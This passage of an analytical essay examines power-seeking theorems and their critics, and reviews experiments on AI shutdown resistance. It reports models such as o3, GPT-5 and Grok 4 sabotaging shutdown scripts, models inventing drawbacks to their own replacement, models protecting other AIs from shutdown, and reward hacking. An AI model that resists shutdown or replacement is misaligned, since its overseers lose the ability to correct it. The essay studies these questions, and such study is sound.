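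The first option is harder for designers than it sounds, because Dreamland would have to match everything the agent could do outside it, and an agent can do far more in the real world than in two small rooms. The second weakens the argument from the theorem more. Suppose the agent gets 2 from the cherry, 1 from the apple and 0 from each parked position. This reward function treats the eight positions alike, but most reward functions in its orbit don't. The orbit has 90 members, and in 72 of them one parked position gets the reward of 2, so the agent would rather be powered down in that exact spot than have either fruit. A defender can treat the eight positions as a single outcome and permute three rewards among three outcomes, which restores the four-to-two majority. But the theorem doesn't count outcomes this way, and choosing to do so requires a claim about which differences between states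 an AI system's goals will depend on.

### Thorstad's other two objections

Thorstad's premise-shifting objection is that the theorem supports a different premise from the one it is supposed to support. The argument that AI will disempower humanity needs what he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain things so far that, if they succeed, humanity permanently loses power. Turner and colleagues' results are about avoiding shutdown. Thorstad thinks they belong later in the argument, as a reply to someone who says that people could just switch off an AI system that was trying to take over. The results give little reason to expect that it would try. Framing them in terms of POWER doesn't help, because POWER measures how well an agent can achieve whatever goals it has, so an agent that wants to save the whales seeks POWER by getting into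 a good position to save them.

The best reply is that one theorem need not establish the whole argument. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) separates the claim that power is useful for most goals from two further premises: that developers will find it hard to be confident, before deployment, that they have trained a default tendency out of an agent, and that a superhuman agent that values power as a means would be catastrophically dangerous. Tarsney defends only the claim about usefulness and says he is unsure how hard alignment will be. Turner and colleagues' results also help the defence because they cover harmless goals as well as dangerous ones. A system with a mundane goal that resists being switched off is already a problem for its operators, whether or not it wants anything more. So the objection succeeds against anyone who cites the theorem for catastrophe,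 but not against anyone who cites it only to show that power is useful for most goals.

Thorstad's other objection, which underlies his example of the old lady, is that involutions, the swaps of rewards between states that the proof uses, are "motivationally inert", because an agent acts only on its own values. The most natural way to make the permutations matter, which he considers, is to say that a shutdown-seeking agent is lucky, since slightly different training could easily have given it one of the many permutations that avoid shutdown. He answers that an agent able to learn values, in a training environment that people have chosen reasonably well, could not easily have ended up with just any permutation. In an earlier version of the critique, *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) argues that a theorem that assumes almost nothing about designers shows at most that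 they need to use some judgement.

A defender can reply that the permutations measure how far training has to shift the odds. In the fruit example, equal counting puts the odds of a death-favouring agent at 1 to 2, and the biased training raised them to 9 to 1, a factor of 18. With one shutdown state among a million end states, reaching 9 to 1 would take a factor of about nine million. That shift requires only about as much information as 23 independent yes-or-no answers provide, and training supplies far more. Thorstad is therefore right that a large number of bad permutations proves little on its own.

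This objection depends on whether the information leads a system towards what people intend. Thorstad himself describes an agent that was rewarded for minimising the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes and learned to put a bucket over its head. He thinks such failures will become rarer as systems come to understand what people mean. He told OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave moral reasons. This shows that the model can recognise the right answer, but an answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what a system would do with real opportunities. The theorem doesn't settle this objection, so both sides need evidence about training.

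### Optimal policies and learned ones

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that in complex environments "even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal", but they still expect their main conclusions to apply to learned policies. That would be reasonable if learned policies were just optimal policies with some errors added, but the two may differ in kind.

The definition of an optimal policy doesn't specify how an agent would acquire one, whereas a learned policy is the product of a training process that adjusts a system in response to feedback on the situations it met. Thorstad describes a distinction between external optimisation, the function that training rewards, and internal optimisation, whatever the trained system itself computes to choose its responses. The two functions can differ, and some researchers doubt that a trained system internally optimises any function at all. Thorstad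 mentions an agent that learned to open chests with keys and came to value collecting keys as well. In places with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Nobody would have predicted this from the reward function it was trained on.

Every policy is optimal for some reward function, because if all states have the same reward, no policy can beat any other. So it doesn't help to say that the key collector must be optimal for some other reward function. The optimality hypothesis restricts an agent's behaviour only when combined with a claim about which reward function the agent optimises, and for an agent in training, that claim is part of the dispute.

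An agent's practical power also depends on what it knows. In Turner and colleagues' example, the environment has five terminal states, and the two rare actions lead to two of them. Suppose rewards are uniform between 0 and 1. While the agent still acts at random, its practical power at the start is the average of one reward, 1/2. Once it has found the other three states, its power is the average of the best of three rewards, 3/4. An agent that knew everything would get the average of the best of five, 5/6. The environment is the same in all three cases, so a result computed from the environment alone can be wrong about what a real agent would find worth seeking. This doesn't show that the conclusion fails for learned policies, and later theorems don't assume optimality.

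### When seeking POWER is a detour

Optimal agents do not always tend to seek POWER. In Turner and colleagues' counterexample, the action that leads to more POWER is optimal for only a third of reward functions. Turner's early blog post *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence* gives an everyday example. Someone can go to college and then enter either of two careers, or go to trade school and then either enter a third career or attend college.

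Trade school leaves all three careers available and college leaves only two, so trade school offers more POWER. But if each career is equally likely to be the best, the best one requires college two times out of three, and going to trade school first would then only waste time. The example breaks the condition that the two choices lead to separate sets of outcomes. Turner and colleagues show that when the sets are separate and the larger one contains a copy of the smaller one's long-run patterns, the choice leading to the larger set tends both to offer more POWER and to be optimal.

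Turner wrote the post in late 2019 to correct his account of the first version of the paper, after Rohin Shah, one of his co-authors, and the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy had found a problem concerning the paper's last theorem. The theorem divided a state's POWER into contributions from the futures open to the agent, and weighted each future by how often it was optimal. According to a comment under the post, the result is that if one set of futures contributes 2K times as much POWER as another, it is at least K times as likely to be optimal.

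Suppose one set of futures is optimal 80 percent of the time and another 20 percent, and each yields an average reward of 0.75 when it is optimal. Multiplying probability by reward gives contributions of 0.6 and 0.15. The first is four times the second, so the theorem implies that the first set is at least twice as likely to be optimal. That is true, but calculating the 0.6 requires already knowing the 80 percent. Turner called the relation "a bit tautological" because both sides depended on the same variable. He softened the wording of his earlier post, though he knew of no mistake in the proofs.

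The published theorem avoids this circularity. Its main condition, that one set of options contains a copy of another, can be checked from a map of the environment, without knowing how often any option is optimal. The correction also shows why removing hypotheses isn't enough. Deleting "contributes 2K times as much POWER" would remove the conclusion, but so would deleting a useful hypothesis. Only working out how to verify the hypothesis reveals that it already contains the conclusion.

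### Rewards for actions and histories

In Turner and colleagues' model, an agent's reward depends only on its current state, so the agent can value being switched off but not obeying the order to switch off or keeping a promise it made an hour ago. Under such rewards, some options are dominated, such as alternating between R1 and R2. If rewards can depend on the whole history, any behaviour in a predictable environment is uniquely best under the reward function that gives 1 to the history that behaviour produces and 0 to every other history.

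We can fit histories into the original model by treating each complete history as a separate end state. The theorem still applies, but the counts change. Suppose the agent in the small environment makes a first move and then three more. If it goes right, each of the three later moves takes it to one of two inner states, so there are eight possible histories, compared with one if it shuts down. Going right therefore beats shutdown for eight-ninths of the permutations of nine different rewards.

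The result changes if histories record actions as well as states. In Turner and colleagues' definition of a terminal state, every action is still formally available but has no effect. If the agent always has two actions after its first move, shutdown is also followed by eight histories, which differ only in the ineffective actions the agent takes. Staying on no longer leads to more histories than shutdown, so the tendency to avoid shutdown disappears. It would be odd for an agent to care which ineffective action it takes after being switched off, but ruling out such preferences is an assumption about goals, and the result in this example depends on it.

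### Gallow's random desires

J. Dmitri Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence*, published in *Philosophical Studies*, starts by granting much of what Thorstad disputes. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. He doubts that this is realistic, since an AI trained for a task seems more likely to want to do that task, but he asks what would follow if it were true.

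Gallow represents the ways the world might turn out as a finite list of "worlds", and Sia's desires as a function that gives each world a number. Desires count as randomly sampled if every world has the same expected number, values above and below that average are equally likely, and each world's number is independent of the others. A technical condition also rules out exact ties. Sia maximises expected utility. Gallow mostly considers what he calls grand-world decisions, in which the description of a world includes what Sia does, so she may care about her own acts as well as their results. For instance, if she wants to calculate digits of π, she may not want to stop calculating to take over the world.

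Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two acts, but with three or more acts there can be a bias. Suppose each world's value comes from the same normal distribution, and Sia can choose between a known world and two different gambles, each a fair coin toss between two further worlds. She picks the known world about 37 percent of the time and each gamble about 32 percent. A gamble's value is the average of two random numbers, so it tends to be less extreme than the known world's value and is less often the best of the three. This bias towards acts that leave less to chance is the first that Gallow identifies. It is limited, because in any grand-world decision among three acts, Sia has at least a 25 percent chance of choosing each one.

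The second bias is towards keeping her own desires. Suppose Sia will end up with outcome a if she changes her desires, and will choose between a and b later if she keeps them. She is comparing one world with the better of two others. If the values of all three worlds come from the same distribution, she keeps her desires two times in three.

Gallow's third bias, towards having more choices later on, works similarly. Sia is offered a different prize each day and can take it, which ends the game, or wait. With ten prizes, the last of which she must take if she has refused the others, she waits on the first day 90 percent of the time, provided all the values come from the same distribution. But Gallow's general definition of random sampling requires only that every world have the same average value, and lets the spreads differ. If Sia has strong feelings about the first prize, for or against,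 and hardly cares about the rest, she is almost as likely to take it as to wait. Gallow's statement of the bias includes the phrase "all else equal", which covers this case.

The third bias resembles Turner and colleagues' result, but Gallow denies that it amounts to a drive for survival or power. In one of his examples, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which has a one-in-six chance of killing her. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. If she commits in advance to a complete plan, she will probably play, because far more plans begin with roulette than with the safe option. The corollary about shutdown favours survival because staying alive keeps choices available in its model, but in this game taking the safe option ends them.

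Gallow finds no general bias towards self-preservation, self-improvement, better technology or more resources, the other items on Bostrom's list. He also points out that an option can be more likely than an alternative and still be unlikely. People who pick a number between one and a billion choose 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but hardly anyone chooses either. Getting rid of humans might leave Sia with fewer choices, since other agents tend to force decisions on her. He concludes that the three biases support the prediction of catastrophe weakly at best.

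Because Gallow allows random desires, his results are useful against someone who defends equal counting. Even under that hypothesis, getting from "keeps options open" to "disempowers people" requires a description of the decisions the agent will actually face. But Gallow's own description is spare, and a superintelligent agent in a world of people with off switches might well face decisions in which having more choices goes with having more control. Southan, Ward and Semler also challenge one of the biases in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals at all.

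### Hypotheses a proof uses but the conclusion doesn't need

Removing hypotheses can mislead in the other direction, when the theorem stops applying and a reader infers that the conclusion has failed. Return to the agent that chooses between death, a cherry and an apple, and suppose that going for either fruit now carries a 1 percent chance of dying. No option on the survival side is an exact copy of certain death any more, because each is a mixture. Turner and colleagues' theorem therefore doesn't apply. (They say themselves that irregular randomness can make the similarity condition hard to satisfy.)

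Let d be the reward for death and c the reward for the cherry. Going for the cherry is worth 0.99c + 0.01d, which exceeds d exactly when c does. The same holds for the apple. So the risk doesn't change whether survival beats death under any reward function, and survival still wins in four of the six permutations. The conclusion therefore holds here without the exact copy that the proof required. The objection that real environments are never perfectly symmetrical identifies a real gap in the theorem's coverage, but it gives no reason to doubt what the theorem says about this agent.

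Tarsney shows the same thing with a larger change to the model, in a paper responding to Gallow and to an earlier version of Thorstad's paper. He agrees with them that nobody had yet given a satisfactory general argument that power is useful for most goals. He criticizes the existing theorems partly for assuming that the agent adds up separate rewards over time. His own model drops both that assumption and the Markov decision process. The agent faces a finite tree of choices and chance events and can assign any utilities to the final outcomes. In this model, power is still useful for most goals under several definitions, to a degree that depends on the definition.

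Tarsney also proves that no such notion of power ranks every pair of options, so in many situations we can't predict anything from the tendency without knowing something about the agent's goals. He thinks the tendency is more predictive for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power.

Some version of the conclusion therefore holds without the assumption that rewards are defined on states. Tarsney still assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and that the probability distribution over utility functions is symmetric, so that swapping utilities between outcomes never makes a function more or less likely. He offers this symmetry as a way to represent ignorance about an agent's goals, but it fails in the fruit example, where training is biased.

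## Testing weaker power-seeking theorems for trained agents

Two later papers try to adapt the power-seeking theorem to trained AI systems. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli) drops the assumption that agents act optimally. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) counts only the goals consistent with an agent's training. Neither change helps much if the disputed assumption reappears elsewhere in the theorem, so for each theorem we need to know what someone would have to show about a trained agent before applying it.

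### Retargetability

Turner and Tadepalli describe a way of making decisions by a function f(X | θ), the probability that the agent brings about some outcome in the set X when its decision procedure has parameter setting θ. The setting could be a utility function or the reward function that developers use in training. Let A and B be two sets of outcomes, such as dying and surviving.

A procedure is *simply retargetable* from A to B (Definition 3.3) if there is a single permutation φ such that, for every θ,

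f(A | θ) > f(B | θ) implies f(A | φ·θ) < f(B | φ·θ).

The same rearrangement turns every setting that favours death into one that favours survival. Proposition 3.4 states that the procedure then chooses B over A for "most" settings, which again means at least half of each orbit, counting ties.

A procedure is *n-fold retargetable* (Definition 3.5) if, for each orbit, there are n permutations that meet three conditions:

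1. Each permutation turns every setting that favours A into one that favours B.
2. The new settings are still among those under consideration.
3. Two different permutations never produce the same setting, even from different starting points.

**Theorem 3.6** states that each orbit then contains at least n times as many settings that favour B as settings that favour A.

The proof counts the members of an orbit that favour B. Suppose k members favour A. The first permutation sends them to k different members that favour B, because a permutation never sends two settings to the same one. The second permutation sends the original k members to k more that favour B, and the third condition ensures that these don't overlap with the previous ones. Repeating this for n permutations gives at least nk members that favour B.

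In the fruit example, suppose death, the cherry and the apple have utilities 10, 5 and 0 in some order, with each setting written as (death, cherry, apple). Death has the highest utility in two settings, (10, 5, 0) and (10, 0, 5). Swapping death's utility with the cherry's gives (5, 10, 0) and (0, 10, 5), and swapping it with the apple's gives (0, 5, 10) and (5, 0, 10). So four of the six settings favour survival.

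The factor of n depends on the third condition, which is easy to overlook. In an example in the paper's appendix, three settings favour death, and each of two swaps turns all three into settings that favour survival. Both swaps produce the same three settings, so the count is three for survival against three for death, instead of six against three.

### Which procedures qualify

A utility maximiser is 2-fold retargetable from death to the two fruits, as the count above shows. Turner and Tadepalli also describe a procedure with a dial numbered from 1 to 6 that chooses death only at 1, so changing the setting from 1 to any other number makes it choose survival. A "stubborn" chooser that picks death at every setting is not retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

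The random chooser ignores its parameter and picks each of the three outcomes with probability 1/3. Nobody can steer it, but it satisfies the definition because no setting makes it favour death, so there is nothing to retarget. Any procedure that favours survival under every setting satisfies the definition for the same reason. In these cases, the hypothesis holds only because the conclusion is already true.

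The random chooser also has to be quite capable. It picks a final outcome at random and then steers towards it, which Turner and Tadepalli liken to driving to a randomly chosen destination rather than turning the wheel at random. A Pac-Man that moved at random would soon run into a ghost, so the examples with several outcomes assume that the agent can reach whichever outcome it selects.

Turner and Tadepalli's bandit learner is closer to a trained agent. It chooses repeatedly among five actions whose fixed rewards it doesn't know in advance. In each of 100 trials, it usually repeats the action that has done best so far, and with probability ε it tries another. After training, it always takes the action with the highest estimated reward. It can miss the best action only by never trying it, which happens with probability at most (1 − ε/4)¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 percent at ε = 0.2. So swapping the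 rewards of two actions almost always changes what the learner does after training, and they prove that it is 4-fold retargetable from one action to the other four. This result assumes less than the original theorem, since the learner can fail to find the optimal action.

### Montezuma's Revenge

The five actions (up, down, left, right and jump) come from *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari adventure game. Turner and Tadepalli point out that the prediction depends heavily on what the permutations rearrange. Suppose going down were the only first move that avoided death. A procedure that is retargetable over moves would tend to choose one of the other four, and die. A procedure that is retargetable over final outcomes would tend to go down, because most outcomes require surviving the first move. Predicting survival therefore requires showing that the procedure is retargetable over outcomes, which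 the bandit result doesn't show.

They then define the outcome as the screen the player sees after 1,000 steps. Far more screens are possible outside the first room than inside it. If an agent could reach every possible screen and chose the one with the highest reward, it would leave the room under most reward functions. The majority is at least n to 1, where n is the number of outside screens divided by the number of inside ones, rounded down. But finding the best screen would require searching every possible sequence of 1,000 moves, and nobody builds agents that way.

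People use reinforcement learning instead, and for this the paper considers a simpler reward, which gives a fixed value to each kind of item the player holds at the end (keys, swords, torches and amulets). DQN, a well-known algorithm from 2015, explores too poorly to leave the first room, whatever the values are. Permuting the values therefore can't get it out, which means it isn't retargetable out of the room.

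A better algorithm might be able to explore the next three rooms, where it could find a sword, while the first room offers only a key. By Turner and Tadepalli's own list of what it could collect, it could finish with both items. If both have positive values, having both always beats having the key alone, so the algorithm would leave the first room under every such setting. Turner and Tadepalli argue instead that if the algorithm stays, it must value the key above the sword, so swapping the two values would send it out. The algorithm satisfies the definition either way, but the result here depends more on the assumption that every item is worth having than on the permutations.

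They expect Go-Explore, a later algorithm that explores much better, to be even more retargetable, and they speculate that more impressive algorithms are generally more retargetable. This is plausible, since developers can direct an algorithm toward many outcomes if it can learn many tasks. But retargetability has to be shown for each training process, and a weak process can lack it.

### The satisficer argument

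Turner argues that satisficers, agents that settle for a good-enough outcome, also tend to seek power, even though they sound safer than agents that insist on the best outcome. He defines a satisficer as an agent that picks at random among all the outcomes whose expected utility reaches some threshold.

Take the utilities 10, 5 and 0 again, with a threshold of 3. If death is worth 0, both fruits pass and the agent is certain to survive. If death is worth 5 or 10, then death and one fruit pass, and the agent picks each with probability 1/2. Survival is therefore more likely in two of the six permutations and tied in the other four. (A caption in the paper says that two-thirds of the permutations strictly favour survival, which is true of the maximiser but not of the satisficer.)

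The effect grows with the number of outcomes. Suppose there are 1,000 possible end states and 600 are good enough, including shutdown. A satisficer then chooses shutdown only one time in 600, even if shutdown is its favourite outcome. A maximiser with the same favourite would shut down every time. So making an agent satisfice instead of maximise can make it less likely to shut down.

This depends on the agent giving every good-enough outcome the same chance. A real satisficer might well take the first acceptable plan it considers. If it always considered shutdown first, it would shut down in 60 percent of the permutations. Turner and Tadepalli's general theorem covers any procedure that depends only on the number of available options and their expected utilities. It doesn't cover this agent, whose choice also depends on the order in which it considers the options. The satisficer argument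 therefore uses equal weighting twice, once across the permutations and once across the outcomes the agent finds good enough.

### What has moved

The general theorem is an improvement because it covers agents that maximise expected utility, agents that minimise it, agents that choose better options only somewhat more often, and many others. A critic can no longer dismiss the tendency just by saying that real agents aren't optimal. But the theorem still requires the set of survival outcomes to contain copies of the alternative, and it still counts permutations equally, so the objection to equal counting still applies.

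Turner and Tadepalli are fairly clear about which parts they haven't proved, and they introduce one passage with "Here is some speculation". They suggest that a highly capable trained agent may pursue goals of its own, and that different reward functions would give it different goals. If so, they say, advanced reinforcement learning would produce power-seeking agents under most reward functions. Applying the theorem to future AI systems requires something like this speculation, because it connects the parameter developers can change to the goals the agent ends up with. They warn in an earlier footnote that training an agent on a reward doesn't guarantee that it will try to maximise that reward.

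### Goals that fit the training

Krakovna and Kramar start from the objection that training shapes an agent's goals. They divide the states of the environment into those the agent visited in training and those it didn't. The *training-compatible goal set* contains every reward function under which the trained agent takes the best action in each state it visited.

They illustrate this with CoinRun, a game that rewards the agent for reaching a coin. In training the coin was always at the end of the level, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" fit the agent's behaviour equally well. When experimenters put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

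The theorem concerns an agent in a new state, where one action leads to shutdown and the others lead to further states the agent has never visited. Some of these states are *recurrent*, meaning the agent can keep returning to them. Let V be the expected number of visits to one such state, with later visits discounted. If the discount factor γ is close enough to 1, V is greater than 1.

Suppose shutting down is strictly best under some compatible reward function, with a reward of s for shutdown and r for the recurrent state. Shutting down is worth γs, and repeatedly returning to the recurrent state is worth at least γrV, so s must be greater than r. If the two rewards are swapped, returning is worth at least γsV and shutting down is worth only γr, so the agent stays on. The swap changes only the rewards of unvisited states, so Krakovna and Kramar conclude that the new reward function is also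 compatible with the training. With n recurrent states of this kind, the shutdown choice is n-fold retargetable, and the agent avoids shutdown for at least n/(n+1) of the compatible goals, or 90 percent when n is 9.

To turn that fraction into a probability, they assume that training picks a goal uniformly at random from the compatible set. They list six assumptions that they would like later work to relax or test:

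- The agent learns a goal during training.
- The goal is a random draw from the compatible set.
- There are finitely many states and actions.
- No reward is negative.
- The discount factor is high.
- The agent cannot get back from the new state to any state it visited in training.

The ban on negative rewards is important. If every state, including shutdown, had a reward of −1, then at γ = 0.99 the agent's total discounted reward would be about −1 for shutting down and about −99 for carrying on. The agent would shut down, and permuting the rewards would not change that, because they are all the same.

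The proof also uses conditions that aren't on the list. It assumes that the agent acts optimally for its learned goal in the new situation, so *The Veto Variable* is a little generous in describing the result as moving the idealisation "from optimality to training-compatibility". The proof also gives the reward for shutdown only once, whereas in Turner and colleagues' model an agent collects it at every step. Suppose shutdown has a reward of 3, a state the agent can visit only every other step has a reward of 2, and all other states have 0. If both rewards recur, a patient agent averages 3 per step from shutdown and 1 from the alternative. Swapping the two rewards changes these averages to 2 and 1.5, so the agent still shuts down.

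Another unlisted condition is that the rewards of unvisited states never affect which action was best in training. The condition holds if the agent couldn't have reached those states from where it trained. Otherwise, a swap could put a large reward one step away from a training state, and the trained agent's action in that training state might no longer be the best.

| | Turner and colleagues | Turner and Tadepalli | Krakovna and Kramar |
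|---|---|---|---|
| How the agent chooses | Optimally | By any retargetable procedure | Optimally for a learned goal |
| What the theorem counts | All permutations of rewards | All permitted permutations of the parameters | Permutations that fit the training |
| Weight of each permutation | Equal | Equal | Equal, and read as a probability |
| What remains to be shown about a real system | That it is close to optimal | That it can be redirected between outcomes | That training picks evenly among compatible goals |

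### Does training pick evenly?

Thorstad concentrates on the uniform draw in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. As in his example of the old lady, he argues that adding bad options does little to make a bad choice more likely, and here he explains why this holds even in a new situation. Someone who has learned not to steal garden snakes will also leave an unattended albino one alone. He argues that current AI models also learn general features, such as theft and danger, which guide them in new situations.

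CoinRun supports him more than one might expect. If training had left the rewards of unvisited states unconstrained, the agent could have done almost anything when the coin was moved. Instead it ran to the end of the level, a simple extension of what it had done before. So the example shows that training can leave a goal ambiguous, but also that the agent doesn't choose evenly among all the goals that fit its training.

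As with equal counting, a defender needs only the weaker condition that training doesn't favour the shutdown goals over their swapped counterparts. That might hold if training contained few examples of shutdown requests, and Thorstad agrees that including more of them could improve safety. But he is right that this is a separate argument about the contents of training data, which the theorem doesn't provide. The compatible set is also usually infinite, so "uniformly at random" has no meaning until someone specifies how to measure the set. Thorstad suggests restricting the rewards to a finite set of values.

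### Experiments on shutdown

Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, has tested directly whether trained models resist shutdown. In the study by Schlatter and colleagues (2026), described in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, thirteen leading models worked through a series of maths problems, running a command to get each new one. Partway through, a message warned that running the command again would trigger a script to shut the model down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted 88 to 95 percent of the time.

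With an instruction to allow shutdown, resistance fell to 0 percent for GPT-5 and 2 percent for o3, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 to comply even if shutdown interfered with its task lowered its resistance only to 67 percent. Telling it that this instruction took priority over any other lowered it to 2 percent.

Thorstad notes that the study covers one task, that nothing harmful was at stake, and that most of the stubborn resistance came from a single model. He suggests reading most of the other results as evidence against widespread resistance. That reading is fair for the runs in which the models were told to allow shutdown, but without that instruction, o3 and GPT-5 resisted nearly every time.

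Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* offers a simpler explanation. The researchers rebuilt the environment and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each condition. They counted the model as complying only if it immediately ran the command that would shut it down.

| Condition | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Told in advance to allow shutdown | 84% |
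| Told that shutdown takes priority over the task | 100% |
| Also told that it will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Shutdown requested only after the task is finished | 100% |

In the 93 percent of runs outside the first row's 7 percent, the model often tried to submit its answers early or save its work rather than commit sabotage. When it failed to comply despite the advance instruction, it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to finish the task or avoid losing its progress. The clearer instructions also ended all resistance by o3 and o4-mini, over 500 samples. The researchers conclude that the models were unsure which of two conflicting instructions to follow. They don't rule out a mild preference for staying on, and a true failure rate of up to about 0.3 percent is compatible with no failures in 1,000 runs.

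A commenter under the post objected that this explanation concedes the main point. The model worked out that being shut down would stop it from finishing its task, and acted on that, which is just the reasoning that instrumental convergence predicts. One of the researchers replied by distinguishing this narrow reasoning about the task at hand from a general tendency toward self-preservation that comes from training. The commenter saw no need for the distinction, since a more capable model could apply the same reasoning to more tasks. The experiment does seem to be evidence for the narrow kind, but it provides little evidence about the general kind, which would worry people most.

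Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and Moresca (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, avoid the conflict between instructions. They asked 23 models whether to replace a deployed system with a new one in 1,000 generated scenarios. Each model judged each case twice, as the deployed system and as its proposed successor. In most models, the assigned role overrode the objective comparison more than 40 percent of the time. As the deployed system, models invented drawbacks to switching that they dismissed as the successor. The bias shrank when the successor was described as a continuation of the same model. These results are better evidence of partiality than the maths task provides, but they measure what models recommend, not what they do to stay running.

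Other evidence is mixed. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports a Google DeepMind finding that self-preserving sabotage almost disappeared without prompts stressing the model's goals. It also reports a university study in which models protected other models from shutdown without such prompts. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews two earlier studies of self-preservation and rates their evidence as weakly positive. One study put 16 models in staged crises where they could keep their goals only by acting harmfully. The review concludes that such evidence can't yet separate instrumental self-preservation from behaviour that the scenario itself prompts. Neither of the reviewed studies looked for slower strategies, such as hiding abilities or gathering resources.

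This evidence bears on the theorems' conclusion because it concerns whether trained models avoid shutdown, but it doesn't confirm the counting argument behind that conclusion, which is that more permutations of the rewards favour staying on than shutting down. In the Google DeepMind experiment, a few extra sentences raised compliance from 7 to 100 percent without changing how many outcomes were open to the model. A defender could reply that the sentences changed the model's goal, and that the theorems allow some goals to favour shutdown. The theorems would then be compatible with both figures, so neither figure would support the counting argument.

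A direct test would be to train the same system many times, permuting the rewards among the outcomes each time, and record how often the resulting agents avoid shutdown. Testing Krakovna and Kramar's version would also require estimating how often ordinary training produces each of the goals consistent with that training.

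## Reading the proof of the no-free-lunch result on inferring values

To find out how often training produces a given goal, we need a way to tell which goal an agent has, and the obvious way is to watch what it does. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017; published at NeurIPS 2018) study the same problem with a human in place of the agent. They argue that nobody can infer what a person values from her behaviour, however much of it they see, without assuming something about how rational she is. The proof of their first theorem is one line long, so it is a convenient example for the third step of the examination, reading the proof.

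### Inferring rewards from behaviour

In reinforcement learning, designers choose a reward function and an algorithm searches for a policy that earns as much reward as possible. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers the reward function from the policy. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced it in 2000 in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, which defines the problem as extracting a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior". The method is attractive when people can show what they want more easily than they can describe it, as with driving. A machine that only copies a driver will drive no better than she does, but one that correctly infers her goals might drive better and might also handle roads she has never driven on.

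Ng and Russell already knew that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) separate the reasons for this. Some of the ambiguity is only about units, like counting money in dollars or cents. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states lead to the same choices as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. As a special case, no behaviour can rule out a constant reward function, because every policy is optimal under it. Amin and Singh call all this "representational" and regard it as fairly superficial.

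Amin and Singh call the rest of the ambiguity "experimental". It comes from watching the agent in too few environments. Suppose the robot in the small house has a discount factor of 0.9, and an observer knows that the study's reward is 1 and knows every other reward except the attic's. Seeing the robot climb the stairs shows only that the attic's reward is more than about 1.11. The observer can learn more by making the stairs slippery, so that some attempts to climb fail and leave the robot where it was. If the robot still heads for the attic when 12 percent of attempts succeed, but chooses the study when only 10 percent do, the attic's reward must be between 1.93 and 2.11. Its actual reward in the example was 2. Amin and Singh prove that an observer who can choose how actions lead from state to state needs only a small number of such experiments to recover a non-constant reward function,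 up to a change of units.

The experiments work because the observer knows that the robot maximises its reward. A robot that *minimised* its reward, with −1 for the study and −2 for the attic, would climb the stairs or refuse in exactly the same conditions, so no experiment with stairs could distinguish the two robots. Armstrong and Mindermann added this ambiguity to the other two, and adding more environments doesn't remove it.

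### The planner-reward model

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p. The planner takes a reward function and returns a policy, so it contains all of the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. If the person's policy is π, then p(R) = π. An observer who sees π has to find both p and R, and any pair that satisfies the equation is *compatible* with π.

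They also assume that the observer knows the environment and the person's whole policy, meaning what she would do in every state. Nobody knows this much about a real person, but the assumption makes the result stronger, because if even this observer cannot find the reward function, more behavioural data would not help.

An example from the paper's appendix shows that two compatible pairs can both describe fairly ordinary people. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a very strong hand. Only one holding would beat her, and Bob is unlikely to have it, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice may call because she wants the money and is relying on the odds, or because she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win and takes his confidence as a sign that he has the winning hand. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, yet both lead her to call. An observer could probably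 tell which explanation was right by watching Alice in other situations. Armstrong and Mindermann reply in a footnote that people who judge each other this way are already making a huge number of assumptions.

### The one-line proof

**Theorem 1** has two halves. The important half states that for every policy π and every reward function R, there exists a planner p such that p(R) = π. So whatever a person does, she could have any reward function at all. To prove it, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. Then p(R) = π. (The other half states that if a planner can produce a policy, some reward function makes it do so, which is true by definition.)

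This proof requires only that the set of planners under consideration include the planner that ignores its input. It does, because Armstrong and Mindermann admit every function from reward functions to policies. To check that the proof uses no facts about human psychology, we can replace the person with a thermostat, and every line still holds. In the off-switch game, by contrast, replacing the rational adult with a toddler invalidates the line in which the payoff of deferring becomes max(U, 0).

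The theorem would still hold if we excluded the strange case of a person whose behaviour has no connection to what she wants. The proof uses the planner that ignores its input because that planner is the easiest to describe, but many others would work. The conclusion depends on the decision to admit every function as a planner, as a small example shows.

### Counting the planners

Suppose Nora drinks either tea or coffee every morning and every evening. There are two states (morning and evening) and two actions (tea and coffee), so she has four possible policies. Her reward for each of the four combinations of time and drink is either 0 or 1, which gives 16 possible reward functions. A planner assigns one of the four policies to each reward function, so there are 4¹⁶ planners, or about 4.3 billion.

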